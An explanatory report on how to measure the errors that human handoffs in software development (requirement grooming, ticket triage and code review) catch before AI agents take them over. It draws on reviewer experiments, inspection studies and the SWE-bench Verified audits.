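# Measuring which errors human handoffs in software development catch before agents replace them

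## What a handoff is and how its error-catching is measured

Software usually passes through several people before it reaches its users. Someone asks for a feature, someone else works out what it should do, a developer builds it, and a colleague reads the code. A handoff is a point in that chain where one person's work passes to another who can question, correct or stop it. In requirement grooming, a team discusses and clarifies planned work before anyone builds it. In ticket triage, someone reads a report or request (a "ticket") and decides whether it is valid, new and urgent, and who should handle it. In code review, someone other than the author examines a code change before it is merged (added to the product's main code).

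Many organisations now give some of these steps to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Whether an agent can adequately replace the person at a step depends partly on how many errors that person was catching, and which ones.

### One request, three handoffs

Suppose an online shop sells to businesses, and a customer asks for a button that downloads past orders as a spreadsheet. The request goes onto the product backlog, the ordered list of what the product still needs, and the team refines the request. *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020), the official description of a widely used way of running software projects, defines refinement as "breaking down and further defining Product Backlog items into smaller more precise items". An older word for this is "grooming". *Product Backlog Refinement*, a guide from the training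 company Mountain Goat Software, lists questions that typically come up at refinement meetings, including what should happen when a user enters invalid data and whether all users may access this part of the system.

A business customer of the shop may have thirty employees with logins, and the request leaves open which of them may see everybody's orders. If a developer asks about access, the product owner (the person who decides what the product should do) can add a rule that only administrators may download the full list. Otherwise, the developer builds the feature without the rule.

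The groomed request then becomes a ticket in the company's issue tracker, addressed to the website team. The person on triage duty notices that the ticket is in the wrong queue, because the billing team stores the old orders, and that the billing team already has a ticket for much the same feature. If nobody noticed, the request might sit unread for months, or two teams might build the same thing. Bug reports go through triage too. According to the triage guide of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, most developers will ignore a bug that affects every platform if it is labelled "Solaris" because the reporter happened to use that operating system. Mozilla's separate rules, *Triage for Bugzilla*, tell whoever finds a severe bug in the wrong component to alert the release managers as well as the component's owner.

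A developer on the billing team now writes the feature and opens a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, describe how reviewers usually comment on particular lines, the author revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round. Here, the reviewer sees that the code hides the button from ordinary employees but doesn't check who is requesting the file, so any employee with the link can download it. This is a functional defect, a fault that makes the software behave wrongly. She also sees forty lines of date-formatting code that the author copied from another module. The copied code works, so this is an evolvability defect, which makes code harder to understand or change without affecting its behaviour.

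The reviewer also learns how the download feature works, which is a benefit separate from catching errors. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, studied teams at Microsoft and found that the main motive for review was finding defects, but that reviews were less about defects than people expected and also spread knowledge and awareness across the team. Some of this benefit may already be disappearing. When Newman and colleagues asked developers at a large software company how review had changed since AI began writing code, half agreed that it had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, and 28 percent disagreed. An agent could catch every error a human reviewer would and still leave the team without a second person who knows the code. The measurements that follow cover only error-catching, not this loss.

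### Catches, escapes and the share of comments

A defect, for the purpose of counting, is any fault in the thing handed over that someone would need to put right: a missing rule in a requirement, the wrong team on a ticket, an unguarded download in the code. An escape is a defect that was present at a handoff and passed through it unnoticed. The catch rate of a handoff is then

catch rate = defects caught ÷ (defects caught + defects escaped)

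where both counts cover only the defects present at that handoff. The missing access rule was there at grooming. The copied date code was not, since nobody had written any code yet, and it would make no sense to hold it against the grooming meeting.

The share of review comments that point to defects is often used in place of the catch rate. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that only about 15 percent of reviewers' comments at Microsoft indicate a possible defect. That figure shows what reviewers comment on, but it doesn't measure the catch rate, which is the share of defects that reviewers catch.

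Suppose reviewers write 100 comments on a batch of changes, and 15 of the comments each identify a different real defect. The catch rate is 75 percent (15 of 20) if the code had 20 defects, but 10 percent if it had 150. The share of comments about defects is 15 percent in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish a very good review from a poor one. A reviewer who found all 20 defects and also wrote 380 comments about naming and layout would have a perfect catch rate, but only 5 percent of the comments would be about defects.

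*Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, makes the same objection with a comparison to smoking. About 15 percent of smokers get lung cancer, yet smoking causes more than 80 percent of lung cancer cases. That seems right, but the post then slightly overstates how many reviews find defects. It assumes an average of four comments per review and infers that more than half of the reviews must have contained a comment about a defect. Four comments at 15 percent make an average of 0.6 defect comments per review, but some reviews will have two or three and others none. If each comment independently had a 15 percent chance of naming a defect, about 48 percent of reviews would contain at least one, and fewer would if defect comments cluster on bad changes. Even a firm figure would not show how many defects the reviewers missed.

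### Catches that a later check would have made

Even an exact catch rate overstates how many more defects would get through if a team removed a step, because later checks would catch some of them. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) describes a series of checks at the AI company Anthropic. Every change goes through automatic tests, AI review and security review, and riskier changes also need human approval. Each layer catches some problems and misses others.

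Suppose a body of code holds 100 defects and human review catches 50 of them. Without review, later tests would have caught 30 of those 50. The remaining 20 are review's unique catches, defects caught at one handoff that no later check would have caught. If the team drops review and puts nothing in its place, 20 more defects reach users, not the 50 that the catch rate of 50 percent would suggest. Tests catch the other 30 before release, but a developer then has to return to the change to fix them.

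Which defects end up in the 20 depends on what the later checks compare the work with. A test would probably catch a date column in the wrong format. The shop's missing access rule is harder to catch. If nobody raises it at grooming, it will be missing from the ticket, and also from the code and the tests, because both are written from the ticket. A reviewer who compares the code with the ticket will find that they match. She might still ask who should see the orders if she knows the customers well, but nothing in the code or the ticket would prompt her to.

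Adding up the unique catches of several steps can understate how many defects would be missed if all those steps were removed. Suppose grooming catches 10 defects, of which review would have caught 8 and the tests none. Grooming then has 2 unique catches when measured with review in place, and review has its 20 when measured with grooming in place. A company that removed both would expect from these figures to lose 22 catches, but it would lose 30, because neither step would be there to catch the 8 defects that both could have caught. This matters for an agent pipeline, a sequence of AI agents and automatic checks that takes work from request to merged code, because it can replace several handoffs at once.

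When an agent takes over a step, the natural measure is the retention rate, which is the share of the defects people caught that the agent also catches. If people caught 50 defects and the agent catches 40 of them, the retention rate is 80 percent. Users won't notice the 10 missed defects if they are all among the 30 that tests would stop anyway. But if all 10 are among the 20 that only review caught, half of those 20 now get through.

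Comparing catch rates would not show whether an agent catches the same defects as the people it replaces. If people catch 50 of 100 defects, and an agent catches 30 of those 50 plus 20 that the people missed, both have a catch rate of 50 percent, but the agent's retention rate is only 60 percent. The agent may be just as good a reviewer overall, but it misses a different set of defects, and the team's other checks developed around the ones that people missed.

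### The unknown denominator

A company can count the defects a handoff caught from its own records, such as review comments and corrected tickets. It can't count all the defects that were present, because an escaped defect leaves no record until someone runs into it, and some never come to light. The denominator of the catch rate is therefore unknown. The retention rate partly avoids this problem because its denominator is the defects people caught. However, it excludes the defects people missed, so an agent's score is the same whether or not it finds them.

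Researchers have several ways around this. They can plant known defects in an artefact, which gives an exact denominator, but invented faults may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. They can collect escapes, the faults that testers and users report later, and trace each one back to the handoffs it passed through undetected. They can classify reviewers' comments, which shows what kinds of problem reviewers raise but not how many they miss. Or they can replay old changes by giving a reviewer or an agent code that contained a bug people have since found. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) does this with 1,800 review tasks built around bugs that people had confirmed and fixed.

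Statistics offers an estimate in place of a count. The method, capture-recapture, is familiar from ecology, where biologists mark the fish from one catch and see how many turn up in the next. With two inspectors, one treats each person's list of defects as a catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics that borrows the technique, gives a standard version of the formula:

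N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of defects each inspector found, m is the number both found, and N is the estimated total. If one inspector finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and 5 are on both lists, the estimate is about 23. Together they found 17, so about 6 remain. If 9 are on both lists, the estimate falls to about 13. Together they found 13, so few or none should remain.

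The formula assumes that the two inspectors are independent and that all defects are equally easy to find, and neither assumption is likely to hold. When some defects are obvious and others subtle, both people find the obvious ones, so their findings overlap heavily and the estimate is too low. Two agents built on the same language model would probably overlap even more, making the underestimate worse. More inspectors help, but *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment and Defect Data* (2014) puts the minimum for a usable estimate at four. A pull request often has only one or two reviewers.

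The estimates are also hard to check. The paper on computer-checked mathematics recounts that Eick and colleagues applied the method, which is meant to work without planted defects, to 13 review sessions on requirements and designs for which nobody knew the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues later tested a range of such estimators on four requirements documents for which they did know the number, but only because someone had put 15 to 29 defects from each document's own history back into it.

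### Agents that review their own code

The question has become pressing because agents are already replacing human handoffs. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. The survey had 377 respondents, all engineers or engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 325 of them completed it. Forty-seven percent said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in showing human review under strain.

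Many of the 47 percent must still have people reviewing code, since 82 percent of respondents in the same survey said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. It is less clear how much this manual review catches. Fifty-eight percent said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. A team can formally keep a handoff while its catch rate falls, which would make the handoff a poor baseline for judging an agent.

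Part of the pressure comes from the volume of changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer at Meta rose 51 percent in a year. At Anthropic, according to Wang, changes per day went from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that grooming no longer works as a filter, because product managers groomed the backlog when engineering time was expensive and now anyone can go from an idea to code. That is a vendor's opinion, and the survey did not test it. If it is true of even some companies, they have removed a handoff more or less by accident.

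Organisations disagree about whether humans should review code. Newman and colleagues cite the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review, and guidelines from the Debian operating system project and the security organisation OWASP that require it for every pull request. They say the futures both sides imagine are rooted in "folk wisdom". Few organisations seem to collect the data that would settle the question for their own code. In the LeadDev survey, 22 percent of respondents said their organisations track escaped defects, and 30 percent said theirs track AI token usage, roughly the amount of text their AI models process.

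## Controlled experiments on how many code defects reviewers find

Reviewers found about half of the known defects in both of the experiments that give the clearest catch rates for code review, which are almost forty years apart. The share they found varied widely by program, reviewer and kind of defect.

### Reading code compared with testing it

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985; journal version 1987), Basili and Selby compared code reading with two kinds of testing. The participants were 42 advanced students at the University of Maryland and 32 professional programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation. The experiment used four programs with 34 faults in total: nine in a text formatter, six in a plotting routine, seven in a set of list operations and twelve in a bibliography program. The faults in the list and bibliography programs were all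 real mistakes from their original development, while the other two programs also had planted ones.

Each person worked on three programs and used a different technique on each. Code readers worked out what each small piece of a program did, combined these findings into a description of the whole, and compared that description with the specification. They never ran the program. Functional testers ran it on inputs they chose from the specification, without seeing the code. Structural testers read the code, tried to execute every statement at least once, and then checked the output against the specification.

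Across all 74 people, readers found 54 percent of a program's faults on average, functional testers about 55 percent and structural testers 41 percent. The professionals did best by reading, although they had mostly used functional testing before and believed it was the most effective technique. They found about 16 percentage points more of a program's faults by reading than the average for the two kinds of testing, and they found 3.3 faults per hour, compared with 1.8 for either kind of testing. The students showed no such advantage for reading over functional testing.

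The techniques also caught different kinds of faults. Readers found nearly half of the interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, while functional testers found 31 percent and structural testers about 25 percent. But functional testers found two-thirds of the control faults, which send a program down the wrong path, and readers found 43 percent. Because each technique started from the same faulty program, the experiment can't show how many of the faults that readers found would have been caught by later testing. The results suggest that reading and testing are poor substitutes for each other even when their overall catch rates are nearly equal.

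### How much reviewers differ

Participants in this experiment found between 0 and 100 percent of a program's faults, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Years of professional experience explained little of this variation (the correlation with number of faults found was 0.22), although the most expert professionals found more faults per program than the juniors (5.0 compared with 3.9).

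Differences in skill do not explain the whole spread. The professionals found about 75 percent of the faults in the list program but only 28 percent of those in the bibliography program, so a person's score depended heavily on which program they reviewed. Chance also matters when a program has so few faults. A reviewer with an even chance of finding each of nine faults will find three or fewer about a quarter of the time and six or more another quarter of the time.

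The faults also cluster by type. Four of the seven in the list program are off-by-one errors, each in a different routine. One routine, for example, reports that a list with a single element is empty. A reviewer who notices the pattern will probably find all four, but may otherwise find none.

This variation makes it hard to set a single human baseline for an agent. An agent that found 55 percent of the faults in these programs would do better than the average session but worse than a large share of individual sessions. If a company wants to replace all its reviewers, the relevant figure is probably the average across its current reviewers, weighted by how many reviews each one does, because that average determines how many defects escape. If the company sends its riskiest changes to one unusually good reviewer, it should compare the agent with that person on those changes. In either case,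 testing one or two reviewers on a handful of defects won't give a stable number.

A company can't get an accurate baseline by asking its reviewers what share of defects they find. After each session, Basili and Selby asked the professionals what share of the faults they thought they had found. On average, they estimated 75 percent but had found 50 percent. Code readers were better than functional testers at telling their good sessions from their bad ones. Estimated and actual scores had a correlation of 0.79 for code reading and no significant correlation for functional testing.

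### Whether more reviewers find more defects

The baseline also depends on how many people look at each change. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested this in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, on a live Lucent Technologies project to write a compiler for a telephone switching system. The project used inspections, an older and more formal kind of review in which reviewers prepare alone and then meet. Over 18 months, the researchers randomly assigned 88 inspections to different arrangements. Each team had one, two or four reviewers, drawn at random from a pool of mainly 11 experienced developers, and some code went to two separate teams. A typical inspection covered about 300 lines.

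Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the experiment gives no catch rate. The researchers counted defects found per thousand lines and relied on random assignment to give each arrangement similar code on average. They had hoped to estimate the total with capture-recapture, but inspectors often found completely different defects, and the researchers judged the method unsuitable. When inspectors have so few defects in common, a single shared defect can change the estimate a lot. If two inspectors find three defects each and share none, the formula estimates a total of 15, with nine still unfound, but if they share one, the estimate falls to 7.

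According to the abstract, none of the arrangements significantly influenced detection, but in the detailed results single reviewers found fewer defects than teams of two or four. This finding rests on only seven inspections, because the researchers dropped the single-reviewer arrangement early to protect the project. The timing makes it somewhat more credible, since inspections at the start of the project found a median of 18 defects per thousand lines and later ones found 10, which should have raised the single reviewers' counts.

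Teams of four found no more defects than teams of two, and two teams of two found no more than one team of four. However, four reviewers should have found roughly twice as many defects as two, because individual reviewers found about as many in larger teams as in smaller ones and their findings seldom overlapped. Porter and colleagues noticed that larger teams rejected a higher share of the issues reviewers brought to meetings, and they suspected that some of those issues were real defects. A modest advantage for larger teams could also have gone unnoticed, because there were only 13 four-person inspections and a typical inspection found three or four defects.

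For a company that requires two approvals on every change, the baseline is all the defects the two reviewers catch between them. An agent that finds as many defects as one reviewer may still be a poor replacement for that reviewer if the other would also find most of them.

### Defects that need information from elsewhere

Some defects are hard to find however many people read the change. Suppose the reviewer of the shop's download feature sees a line that fetches a company's orders. The line looks correct, but the function it calls, which is in an unchanged file, also returns cancelled orders, so the spreadsheet totals are wrong. She can find this defect only if she opens that file or already knows how the function behaves.

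Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000), in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, analysed the hard-to-find defects in an inspection experiment and found that many were "delocalised", meaning that the information needed to recognise them was spread through the software. Earlier support for inspection had come largely from procedural programs. Object-oriented code divides a program into classes whose methods call one another, so a reader often has to follow several calls to learn what one line does.

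In *Practical Code Inspection for Object-Oriented Systems*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood describe the participants in their three studies as third-year undergraduates with at least two years of programming experience but no experience of inspecting code. The students read Java at about 100 lines an hour, close to published industrial rates. Someone who has worked on a system for years would know better which other file to open, so delocalised defects may be less of a problem for experienced teams. But a new employee or a reviewer from another team is in much the same position as the students.

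I don't think this conflicts with Basili and Selby's finding that code readers were better than testers at finding interface faults. The longest program in that study was 365 lines, so whatever a reader needed to know was at most a few pages away.

Reviewers can also miss a defect when everything needed to see it is on the screen. Lippert, in *Analysis vs code review*, gives an example from work on Coverity, a tool that automatically searches source code for defects. Some error-handling code creates a new error object but never raises it, so the program continues as if no error had occurred. Anyone can confirm the mistake once it is pointed out, but it is much harder to notice at the end of a hundred-line block, partly because reviewers often don't look closely at error-handling code. Lippert adds that other defects do require searching many files. This is a practitioner's experience, not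 backed by statistics, but it distinguishes two abilities that a single catch rate combines: noticing that something is wrong and finding the information that proves it.

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) gave 50 participants, most of them professional developers, one small and two larger code changes to review. Working memory capacity, the amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once, was associated with success at finding delocalised defects. Reviewers also performed significantly better on small changes, according to the survey of earlier work in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*.

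Baum and colleagues also tested whether some orders of presenting a change make review more efficient. An experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, summarised in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), gives clearer evidence. In it, 106 practitioners and students each reviewed a change and were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. Two reviewers who read the same change in the same order may therefore both miss a defect in the last file.

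Security flaws often depend on distant code too, because a line that displays text may be safe or dangerous depending on where the text came from. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) planted vulnerabilities in a web application, Anchor CMS, and asked developers to find them. An article on HackerNoon, a technology publishing site, considers this experiment alongside studies of real review comments and concludes that developers can identify certain problems, such as cross-site scripting (where an attacker gets a web page to run malicious code), but that review is relatively ineffective at finding security issues overall. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* reports that agents also have trouble with non-local bugs.

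### Reviewers who start from an AI's review

Tufano and colleagues tested how people review code when they already have an AI's review. They recruited 29 developers and planted 48 issues in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. About 14 of the issues were functional defects, and the rest were evolvability defects such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. Of the 72 reviews the developers wrote, a third started from scratch, a third from a review by GPT-4, and a third from a list of every planted issue, which the researchers had compiled but presented as an AI's work.

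Developers found a median of 50 percent of the planted issues whether they started from scratch or with GPT-4's review. Those who started with GPT-4's review reported more issues in total, an average of 11.8 per review compared with 7.7, but the additional issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity on a scale from one to three, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's other findings an average of 1.6.

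GPT-4's reviews named 42 percent of the planted issues on average, so the developers added few of the ones it had missed. They seem to have looked mainly at the code GPT-4 had flagged. In reviews they started from scratch, developers commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 in reviews that started from GPT-4's. This could make a second reviewer less useful, because two people who read the same AI review before looking at the code may well miss the same defects.

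The experiment is too small to show that the AI's review made no difference to detection. The estimated effect on the odds of finding a planted issue is almost exactly zero, but given the standard error, the true effect could be anything from about halving the odds to about doubling them. A developer who would find 50 percent of the issues alone might find anywhere from roughly 33 to 67 percent with the AI's review.

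GPT-4 is also an old model. Developers who received the complete list kept nearly all of it, so a current model that identifies more of the planted issues would probably raise the catch rate. It might not save time, since even developers with the complete list were no faster than those who started from scratch. Attention would also remain a concern, because the defects a better model misses may be in the places where reviewers have stopped looking. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before they see the AI's review.

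Some newer experiments have studied what developers think of AI assistance. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Developers there tried one tool that supplied a review upfront and another that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred the upfront review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) covers attitudes to security fixes written by language models. Such preferences affect whether people will use a tool, but they are weak evidence of how many defects people will find with it. The NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation programmers, for example, preferred functional testing but found more faults by reading code.

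### How far the results apply to daily review

Using students as subjects may not be a serious problem. In Basili and Selby's experiment, one group of professionals and two groups of students looked for faults in the text formatter. Across the three techniques, the professionals found about 47 percent of the faults, and the student groups found 45 and 36 percent. The professionals had ten years of experience on average and the students less than two. The professionals' version was in a different programming language, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it gives little reason to think that professionals would have done far better on a small, self-contained program. Their advantage in daily work may come mostly from knowing their own system, and they lose that advantage in an experiment with unfamiliar code.

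Several other features of the experiments probably make the catch rates too high. Participants knew that they were looking for defects, and many had a lot of time. The professionals in the 1985 experiment spent an average of 2.75 hours on each program. A reviewer with a queue of pull requests is unlikely to spend that long on each one. The programs were also small enough to read from beginning to end, so they could contain few of the delocalised defects that reviewers of a large system face.

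Other features of the experiments push the rates down. Tufano and colleagues excluded issues that were very easy to detect, such as bugs that crash the program. The programs in the 1985 experiment had no comments, which Basili and Selby describe as a worst case for code readers. It isn't clear whether these biases outweigh the ones that push the rates up, so a company shouldn't assume that its own reviewers catch half of the defects in the code they review.

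Reviewers found about 50 percent of the defects in both experiments, but the 1985 figure is almost entirely about faults in a program's behaviour, while most of the issues in the 2024 experiment were evolvability defects. A team could match the 2024 figure by catching every duplicated block and misleading comment while missing most of the bugs. An agent's score on the same material would be just as ambiguous unless the team counted the two kinds of defect separately.

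## What reviews of requirements and backlog grooming catch

Reviewers seem to catch a smaller share of the faults in written requirements than in code. In the main experiments, teams of three found about a fifth to a half of the known faults in a requirements document, while single reviewers found about half of the known defects in a program. None of these experiments involved a grooming meeting, and very few studies have measured grooming directly.

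### Several teams reading the same document

In N-fold inspection, N teams inspect the same requirements document independently, and a moderator merges their lists of faults. Martin and Tsai proposed the method in *N-Fold Inspection* (1990) and tried it in a pilot study where ten teams inspected the requirements for a railway control system. Each team found only a small part of the faults that the ten found together. The document may also have contained faults that all ten missed, so the pilot doesn't show what share of all the faults the teams caught.

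In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents*, Schneider, Tsai and Martin (1992) planted a known number of faults in a requirements document so they could measure what share reviewers found. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) report in *A Review of Software Inspections* that the document contained 99 planted faults and that nine teams of three students from a graduate software engineering course reviewed it. Each team found an average of 35 percent of the faults, and the nine teams together found 78 percent. No fault was found by all nine teams, which the experimenters took as support for their view that parallel teams don't duplicate each other's work.

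That seems overstated. The nine teams found an average of about 35 faults each, or roughly 313 counting repeats, but only 77 different faults, so about four teams found each one on average. Some faults were also much harder to find than others. If every team had had a 35 percent chance of finding each fault, independently of the other teams, the nine teams would have missed about two of the 99 faults, but they missed 22.

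The whole exercise took 324 person-hours, or 36 for each of the nine teams. An average team needed about one person-hour per fault, but the other eight teams needed almost seven for each fault they added. The extra time may be justified for a railway control system, but probably not for a web shop.

Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi report six more experiments in *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, using two much shorter documents. A two-page document described a system for a costume shop and had 18 planted faults, and a three-page document described a missile launcher and had 17. Teams of final-year students found 39 percent of the costume shop faults and 36 percent of the missile launcher faults, close to the railway result. Teams of students who had taken only two programming courses found 20 to 23 percent. Students who had 40 minutes for the costume shop document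 did about as well as students who had 20.

The researchers fitted a simple model to these results. They ranked the faults from easiest to hardest. A single team has a 90 percent chance of finding the easiest fault, and the chance falls in a straight line to zero. Beyond that point are faults that no team will find. For final-year students, the findable faults made up about 80 percent of the total, so one team should find

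0.8 × 0.9 ÷ 2 = 36 percent

because the average chance of finding a findable fault is half of 90 percent. By the same model, two teams would find about 50 percent of all faults and three about 58 percent, so a second team adds much more than a third.

The 80 percent ceiling is less convincing, because seven teams found an average of 83 percent of the costume shop faults. An eighth team, or one person who has worked in a costume shop, might find a fault that those seven missed.

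### Reading with a checklist or a scenario

How reviewers read also affects the catch rate. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, had 48 graduate students inspect two specifications in teams of three. One, for a steam generator's water-level monitor, had 42 known faults, and the other, for a car's cruise control, had 26. The researchers found these faults in the documents rather than planting them, so the reviewers' true catch rates would be lower if the researchers missed any.

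The experiment compared three ways of reading. Ad hoc reviewers received only a list of fault types. Checklist reviewers all received the same set of detailed questions, such as whether all interfaces are clearly defined. In a scenario team, each reviewer followed a different procedure for finding one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

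Scenario teams found 51 percent of the faults, compared with 35 percent for the other teams. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies and found a similar difference, 38 percent compared with 21 percent (*Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*). Checklists were the industry's standard method, but they did no better than ad hoc reading in either experiment.

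The result for professionals is less reliable than it looks. The 21 percent combines ad hoc teams, which averaged about 26 percent, with checklist teams, which averaged 16 percent, so part of the apparent gain from scenarios comes from the checklist teams' low score. The average for each method also comes from only four inspections. A team that used scenarios in the first round had to use them again in the second, so one unusually good team could raise the scenario average twice.

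Still, the ranking was the same in two groups of people, and the student experiment makes the explanation more plausible. The researchers estimated that the scenarios addressed only about half of the faults the checklist covered. Yet students using scenarios were better at finding the faults they were looking for and no worse at finding the rest, so giving each reviewer a narrow job doesn't seem to have made them overlook other faults.

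In a related technique, perspective-based reading, one person reads as a tester, another as a designer and another as a user. According to a University of Maryland summary, it was effective for both individuals and teams on generic documents in a study with NASA professionals. A grooming meeting with a tester, a designer and a developer may provide some of this benefit by accident, if each thinks about their own part of the work.

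The results for meetings are less encouraging for grooming. After reading alone, each team in these experiments met to combine the faults its members had found. In their meetings, the professionals found new faults amounting to 5.0 percent of the total, but failed to record 6.7 percent that someone had already found. Porter and colleagues also describe an experiment with 21 graduate students in which some reviewers read the document a second time on their own instead of meeting. Those reviewers found more faults in total than the ones who met.

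Porter and Votta held their meetings without the people who wrote the specifications, so their experiments could not record faults that emerge only when someone answers a reviewer's question. In grooming, the product owner is usually there to answer, and such faults may come to light. For example, a developer might ask whether cancelled orders belong in the shop's spreadsheet, expecting a quick yes, and learn that the customer's accountants would reject a file that included them.

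### Kinds of fault in a user story

Porter and Votta divided requirement faults into omissions, where the document leaves out something important, and commissions, where it contains something incorrect, redundant or ambiguous. Both occur in user stories, the short descriptions of a feature from the user's point of view that many agile teams use. The online shop's story might read: "As a business customer, I want to download my company's past orders as a spreadsheet, so that I can check our spending." With a few notes attached, it could contain any of these faults:

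- **Omission:** nothing in the story limits who may download the whole company's orders.
- **Ambiguity:** "past orders" could mean delivered orders or every order placed before today.
- **Contradiction:** one note asks for all orders since the account was opened, and another limits the file to twelve months.
- **Wrong fact:** a note says that stored order totals include tax, but the billing system stores them without it.

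A careful reader can find a contradiction in the requirements from the text alone, but a wrong fact about the billing system looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that system. Kantorowitz and colleagues planted missing information, missing functions, contradictions and ambiguities in their experiments, but no category of plain factual errors. We can therefore infer little from their catch rates about how often reviewers catch factual errors that only someone from the billing team would recognise.

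Research on user stories has concentrated on faults visible in the text. In *Improving agile requirements*, Lucassen, Dalpiaz and colleagues (2016) proposed 13 quality criteria for user stories, built a tool to check some of them automatically, and evaluated it on 1,023 stories from 18 companies. The tool looks for problems such as a missing role, two requests in one story, or a story that duplicates another. The shop's story names a role and makes a single request, so it could pass such checks even though it omits the access rule. Counts of these defects show how well a company writes its stories, but they are weak evidence of how often it would build the wrong thing.

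### What surveys and late changes show about grooming

No published study seems to give a catch rate for grooming meetings. The closest evidence is about problems that remain after any discussion the team has had.

The largest source is a series of international surveys called Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering (NaPiRE). Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2017) reported answers from 228 companies in ten countries. Nearly half of respondents put incomplete or hidden requirements among their most important problems, and about a third named "moving targets" (goals or requirements that keep changing). Some also blamed these problems for failed projects.

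Many omissions therefore probably escape. But the survey collected people's opinions about their projects, not counts of faults, so it can't show how many omissions the same companies caught. A company where grooming catches nine out of ten omissions might still name omissions as its worst problem, because people remember the one it missed.

A raw count of requirements that change after work has begun overstates grooming escapes, unless someone checks whether the information behind each change was available at grooming. If the shop's product owner adds the administrator rule when the feature is half built, that is a grooming escape, since somebody could have asked about access earlier. But no meeting could have caught a change that arises because the customer has since reorganised and now wants a separate file for each department. The issue tracker records both changes as an edited ticket.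 Agile teams also leave some details open on purpose until they have seen a first version, so some late changes are planned.

### How many real tickets are too vague

The best figures on vague tickets come from an attempt to repair an AI benchmark. In SWE-bench, an AI agent gets a resolved ticket from one of 12 open-source Python projects and writes a fix, which is then run against tests the agent can't see. Because an agent could fail if the ticket didn't contain enough information, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tickets (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers separately rated each description from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant that it was too underspecified to be a fair test, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating. By this standard, 38.3 percent of the tickets were too vague.

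In one ticket from the machine learning library scikit-learn, the reporter points out that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" A developer can't tell from this whether to make the setting work or remove it. The maintainers decided to phase it out with a warning, and settled the warning's wording in a discussion the agent never sees. In a grooming meeting, someone could have asked what the maintainers wanted.

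The 38.3 percent is probably high, because one severe rating was enough to flag a ticket. On average, each of the three developers flagged somewhere between about 13 percent of tickets as too vague, if they never flagged the same ticket, and 38 percent, if they always agreed. OpenAI itself called its filtering "likely to be overzealous". The developers were also not necessarily experts in the projects, so some tickets that puzzled them may have been clear to a maintainer.

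On the other hand, the sample makes vague tickets look rarer than they are, because every ticket in SWE-bench led to a merged fix and reports too vague for anyone to act on were left out. Tickets for planned features at a company may also differ, since a product owner writes them for a known team. The figures are most useful as a rough estimate of how often a capable newcomer would need to ask a question before starting. An agent given only the ticket is in much the same position, though the figures don't show whether it would ask.

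Careful readers can still miss many serious faults. The 2024 review, which also covered the tests, produced a benchmark of 500 tasks in which none of the three developers had reported a serious problem. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers audited 138 of these tasks, chosen because the o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4 percent of the 138.

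That is 82 tasks, so three reviewers had missed a serious fault in at least 16 percent of the 500. Many of these faults were in tests that accepted only one way of writing the code. But in 26 tasks, the tests required behaviour that the description didn't mention. One of these came from the mathematics library SymPy, where a single code change had fixed three problems. The description mentioned only one of them, but the tests checked all three. The 2024 reviewers could have found this by comparing the description with the tests.

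OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from training. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". These are good reasons not to use SWE-bench Verified to compare current models, but they don't undermine the human ratings from 2024 in the same way, because a model's memorisation doesn't affect whether a person finds a ticket vague.

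### Catches that leave no record

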